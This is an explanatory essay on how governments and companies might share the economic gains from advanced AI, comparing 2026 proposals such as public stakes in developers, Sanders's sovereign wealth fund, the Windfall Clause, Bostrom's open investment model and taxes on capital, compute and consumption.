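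The United States could also retaliate, and Brookings expects that it might do so by attaching conditions to chip sales or applying pressure through its security alliances. American export rules already cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California. Taiwan has perhaps the strongest position in the supply chain but depends heavily on American military support. These countries are more likely to benefit if American officials quietly take their role in the supply chain into account than if the countries issue an ultimatum, and Brookings advises them not to use that role as a threat.

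Tom Davidson, writing in Forethought's newsletter in May 2026, argues that allies will have little bargaining power unless they are prepared to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States, an idea he admits is far outside mainstream politics. He also suggests that allies demand a way to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks a promise to share its AI. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to that before the allies lost their bargaining power.

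Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to build the first AGI, partly because its members could restrain one another if one became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population. The coalition might include every country that makes essential chip parts, which would leave countries outside it with much less bargaining power. Forethought wants those outside countries to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. Countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh, which control no essential part of the chip supply chain, would have few ways to enforce those assurances.

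## How could governments share out the gains?

The US government is much better placed than Kenya's or Bangladesh's to claim part of the income from AI, because most leading developers are subject to US tax law. In 2026 politicians, economists and the developers themselves proposed several ways to do this. The plans draw on different sources, and each raises money only if the income from AI ends up in the source it draws on.

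| The government takes a share of | It raises a lot if | It raises little if |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | Developers keep high profits | Competition removes the profits |
| Profits | Developers report high profits at home | They make losses or shift profits abroad |
| Sales of inference | Customers spend heavily on hosted models | Prices collapse, or customers run open-weight models themselves |
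| Compute | Chips are expensive and in demand | Companies build their data centres elsewhere |
| Land and energy | Sites and electricity hold back growth | They stay a small part of costs |
| Consumption | People spend the gains, whoever earned them | Owners reinvest most of their income |

Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, so a tax on their profits would probably have raised nothing. A 5 per cent tax on their combined sales, which were running at about $108 billion a year, would raise $5.4 billion, or $16 per US resident. Five American companies expected to invest over $700 billion in 2026, and a 5 per cent tax on that spending would raise $35 billion, or about $100 per resident. A tax that doubled the price of electricity for Anthropic's chips would raise only about $2 billion, because electricity costs the company roughly 3 cents per dollar of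 revenue.

Customers would pay part of the taxes on sales and compute, especially if competition had already pushed prices down to cost. An advantage of a consumption tax is that governments don't have to guess who will gain. If chip makers or landowners collect the gains, they pay the tax when they spend the money.

### The American debate in 2026

On 6 April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds company shares or other assets on behalf of citizens (date from Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would invest in leading AI developers and in companies that use AI, and it could pay its returns to households (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory"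 and offers grants to people who want to develop them.

President Trump confirmed on 5 June that he was considering public stakes in AI companies. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. Deutscher cites a report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. Trump's government had already acquired shares in Intel, US Steel and several mining companies. In May it had agreed to give about $2 billion to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares. But *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans a stake in OpenAI.

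Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on 18 June. Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, any AI company with yearly sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the public half of the company. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to separate their AI business from any other lines of business, rules would stop them from moving abroad to avoid the tax, and the fund could not sell its shares or bail out AI companies.

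The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could at first pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

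Trump said that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart". They differ more on control, because Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that would harm the public, such as by causing widespread job losses. Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that Altman "was not enthusiastic".

On 2 July news outlets reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. Altman wanted every leading AI company to do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at between 1 and 5 per cent. The companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them.

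Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, puts more emphasis on taxes. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that governments should first try to slow job losses, for instance by rewarding employers who keep their staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he thinks much of the labour force would probably need long-term income support. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He also suggests universal capital accounts, which would give people their own investments.

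Anthropic published a plan alongside the essay that ties each policy to a level of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, Anthropic would widen access to existing capital accounts and let these accounts, now limited to index funds, hold other assets too. At 10 per cent, it would prioritise more generous unemployment insurance. It suggests wealth funds and equity sharing only for unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain about what to do in that case. But a government that waits for mass unemployment before acquiring shares will have to take them from owners who have become much richer and more influential, or buy them at a much higher price.

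Roll Call considered Sanders's bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If the current Congress does not pass it, the bill lapses in January 2027 and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. In October, Cameron (2026) described Trump and Sanders in *Silicon Valley Socialism* as finding common ground on bad policy. Anthropic's share sale in November made it possible to price both men's ideas. At the sale's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5 per cent of the company was worth $75 billion, and the half that Sanders wants was worth $750 billion.

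### What would a public stake pay?

Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion, a little less than Anthropic was worth at its share sale, gives the government 5 per cent of its shares. The stake would be worth $65 billion, or about $190 for each US resident. The government could pay that out only once, by selling the shares. If it kept them and paid out a return of 4 per cent a year, each resident would get less than $8 a year.

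| Public stake | Value | Per resident, paid once | Per resident each year at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of $1.3 trillion | $65 billion | $190 | $7.60 |
| 5% of $13 trillion | $650 billion | $1,900 | $76 |
| 5% of $130 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $19,000 | $760 |
| 50% of $14 trillion (Sanders's estimate) | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) quotes Trump's promise that "the public will become very rich". A 5 per cent stake could come close to that only if the companies became perhaps a hundred times more valuable. To give investors a 4 per cent annual return, a company worth $130 trillion would have to generate $5.2 trillion a year, which is more than 4 per cent of today's world output. People who believe developers will dominate expect roughly that future. A small public stake therefore works like insurance against that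 outcome, as long as the company keeps honouring its shareholders' rights. If competition keeps developers' profits low, the stake pays almost nothing, but people would already be gaining from cheap AI.

Sanders's figure of $1,000 is based on the fund paying out 5 per cent of its value, or $350 billion, each year. Since the fund could not sell shares, the money would have to come from dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of the same kind, so they would have to pay their other shareholders $350 billion too. The total of $700 billion is about what all S&P 500 companies pay in dividends in a year. Sanders conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable, so early payments would probably be much smaller than $1,000.

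Sanders compares his plan with Norway's oil fund, which Zuckerman values at over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per Norwegian. But Norway set up its fund so that the country would depend less on oil. It invests oil income in thousands of companies around the world, whereas Sanders's fund would hold shares in one industry and could never sell them. Cameron likewise argues that Silicon Valley companies are too different from the industries that usually pay for such funds.

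OpenAI's version of the fund would spread the risk better, because it would also own companies that use AI. If price wars ruined the developers, the banks and drug companies buying cheap AI might become more valuable. But they might have to pass their savings on to customers, and then the fund would gain little from either group.

### Promises made before the money arrives

AI companies could also volunteer to share their gains. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They measured profits against world output so that the thresholds for giving would rise as the economy grew. In their illustrative version, a company owes nothing on annual profits below 0.1 per cent of world output. It owes 1 per cent of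 the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that.

World output is now about $120 trillion, so the first threshold would be $120 billion. Anthropic's share price in November was consistent with a profit of about $169 billion in the early 2030s. Even without any growth in world output, the company would owe only about $0.5 billion of that. If it earned $2.4 trillion, it would owe

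0.01 × $1.08 trillion + 0.20 × $1.2 trillion ≈ $251 billion

A company might sign the clause because it costs shareholders little unless they become extremely rich, and because signing earns goodwill with the public and staff. But a company earning trillions might be powerful enough to escape the contract. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns for a similar purpose, then removed the cap before anyone reached it. Payments under the clause also depend on profits, so there would be none if competition passed the gains on to users.

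Schnidman and Korinek argue in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies* that a developer would do more good by charging less than by maximising the profits it gives away. In the earlier example, a service costs $5 a month to run and is worth $100 to one person and $30 to another. If the developer charges $95 and donates its whole margin, it gives away $90, the first person gains $5 and the second goes without. If it charges both people $5, they gain $120 between them.

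The developer could also charge people different prices, which Schnidman and Korinek recommend to help people in poor countries. At $60 for the first person and $5 for the second, both still buy the service, and the developer has $55 to give away. They add that using AI for research and investment before consumption would raise growth and welfare. They also say a developer must take particular care over safety, because competition would provide too little of it.

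Low prices help people only if they use AI or buy from companies that do. Someone who has lost a job to AI may need help with rent more than cheaper AI. Low prices also conflict with public stakes in developers, because a government that relied on dividends from them would have a reason to want high prices.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes sharing the gains through ownership. People and governments all over the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies. In Bostrom's example, any single country could own up to perhaps 20 per cent. Ordinary shares would carry one vote each and be open to everyone. Shares with ten votes each might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders might hold shares with a thousand votes each.

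The host government would still regulate safety, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. Spreading the data centres over several countries would make the promise harder to break. Bostrom hopes that rival powers invested in the company would be less inclined to race against or attack it, and that influential shareholders everywhere would defend the company's property rights.

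Bostrom also thinks his model would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership. Even if every American had an equal share of such a project, the worldwide Gini coefficient of ownership would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership in general. This comparison probably understates inequality under his model, since founders and early investors own far more of an AI start-up than the average saver does. As Bostrom admits, poor people could buy hardly any shares, though governments and charities might buy some for them. A binding promise never to impose special taxes on the company would rule out Sanders's plan and perhaps other ways of helping poor people.

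### Which policies reduce inequality most?

The September 2026 model by Growiec and colleagues compares most of these instruments. It starts from the point that a basic income does not by itself close the gap between rich and poor. If one person has $20,000 a year and another has $100,000, giving each $10,000 leaves the richer one still $80,000 ahead, so the effect on the gap depends mostly on who pays for the basic income.

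Suppose machines do all the work, and one person receives $1 million a year from capital while another receives nothing. A 50 per cent tax on capital income, with the revenue split equally between them, would leave them with $750,000 and $250,000, halving the gap. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital, could produce the same incomes by transferring half of the first person's capital to a fund they both own equally.

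| Policy, with any revenue paid out equally | Inequality in what people own | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital or compute | No change | Falls |
| Permits to build compute or robots | No change | Falls |
| Tax on energy or land | No change | Falls, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | No change | Falls, but by less |
| Tax on AI services, such as a token tax | No change | No change |

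These long-run results have the same direction whether AI automates some essential tasks or all of them. A token tax fails because, in the model, the share of income going to AI software shrinks to zero, leaving nothing to tax. Before then, it can reduce inequality even more than a capital tax because very few people own the software. A token tax could therefore be a sensible temporary measure, but a government would have to replace it before coming to depend on the revenue.

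Growiec and colleagues prefer basic capital to a capital tax partly because payments from basic capital grow automatically with the economy. Legislators would have to keep raising a basic income, and capital owners would lobby them not to. Basic capital would keep working only if people could not sell their stakes. Otherwise some would sell early, perhaps to pay off debts, and ownership would become concentrated again.

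In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, countries cap the production of compute and robots, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies have to pay before they build anything, which makes the charge harder to avoid than a tax on later profits.

Land cannot move abroad, and utilities already meter electricity, so both are easy to tax. But natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, and land is hard to value separately from the buildings on it. A steady consumption tax discourages investment less than a capital tax does, though it takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they have. A consumption tax might also stop working if AI systems used much of the world's output for purposes other than human consumption.

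The model predicts the direction of effects but not their size, so it can't be used to determine how high any tax should be. The ranking could change if a developer earned a lasting monopoly profit, because a tax on AI services or a stake in that developer would then keep its value.

### Should a government own what it regulates?

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict between owning a company and regulating it. Suppose a safety rule would delay new models and cut the value of every AI company by a tenth. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment to each American would eventually fall by about $100. If the government instead held 5 per cent of the same companies, the payment would fall by about $10. Voters might not notice a loss of $10, but a politician who proposed the rule under Sanders's plan would have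 to justify a loss of $100 to them.

The government already has some interest in the companies' success, because it takes 21 per cent of their taxable profits. It could limit the conflict further by giving the shares to an independent fund and leaving safety to a separate agency. It could also accept non-voting shares, but then it would lose the control Sanders considers essential. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits.

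In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) argues that a government with so much at stake would make sure the companies never failed. Sanders's bill partly addresses this by banning bailouts with the fund's own money, but a future Congress could rescue a company by other means or repeal the ban.

Companies may want the government as a shareholder for this reason. Zuckerman suspects that a wealth fund would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from regulation and from Chinese competition. Giving away 5 per cent of its shares would be a low price for a company to pay for that protection, because its other owners gain if friendlier treatment raises its value by more than 5.3 per cent. A ban on cheap foreign models could easily raise it by more than that, and American users would pay for it through higher prices.

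A tax that Congress imposed on every large developer would be less open to this kind of bargain than a gift that a chief executive negotiates with the president. But Sanders's version would affect competition in its own way. Under the bill, a company with $199 million in sales owes nothing, while one that reaches the threshold hands over half its shares. The tax would also apply to companies that reach the threshold later, according to AP's report in Newsday (2026). Investors in a promising start-up would expect to lose half their stake just as it became a serious rival to the established developers.

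### Capital that moves and people left out

Owners can move chips and profits to countries with lower taxes. An Nvidia chip that rents for about $4.90 an hour uses about 18 cents of electricity in that time. A 5 per cent tax on the rent would be about 25 cents, so it would cost an operator more than if the price of electricity doubled. Companies already look for cheap electricity when they choose sites, so a tax of this size in one country could lead them to do a good deal of their new building elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues think capital taxes would often require international cooperation.

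The economist Mark Garman has proposed that companies contribute shares to a country's public fund according to their sales there. A developer that moved its headquarters to Dubai would still owe a contribution for its American customers unless it stopped selling to them. Taxes on consumption, or on tokens used within the country, are hard to escape for the same reason. The United States could probably enforce such a rule on its own because its market is so large. A small country would have more trouble, because a developer could stop selling there.

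Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, although he justifies it by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". If it split $350 billion a year equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43. An American politician has little reason to propose that. Other governments can tax AI sales in their own countries, though they risk American retaliation. Foreigners could also buy shares under Bostrom's plan if they had the money. For people in Kenya or Bangladesh, lower prices in poor countries or a Windfall Clause that named them as beneficiaries may be more realistic than a vote in Congress. But both options depend on a developer still having profits and being willing to give some up.
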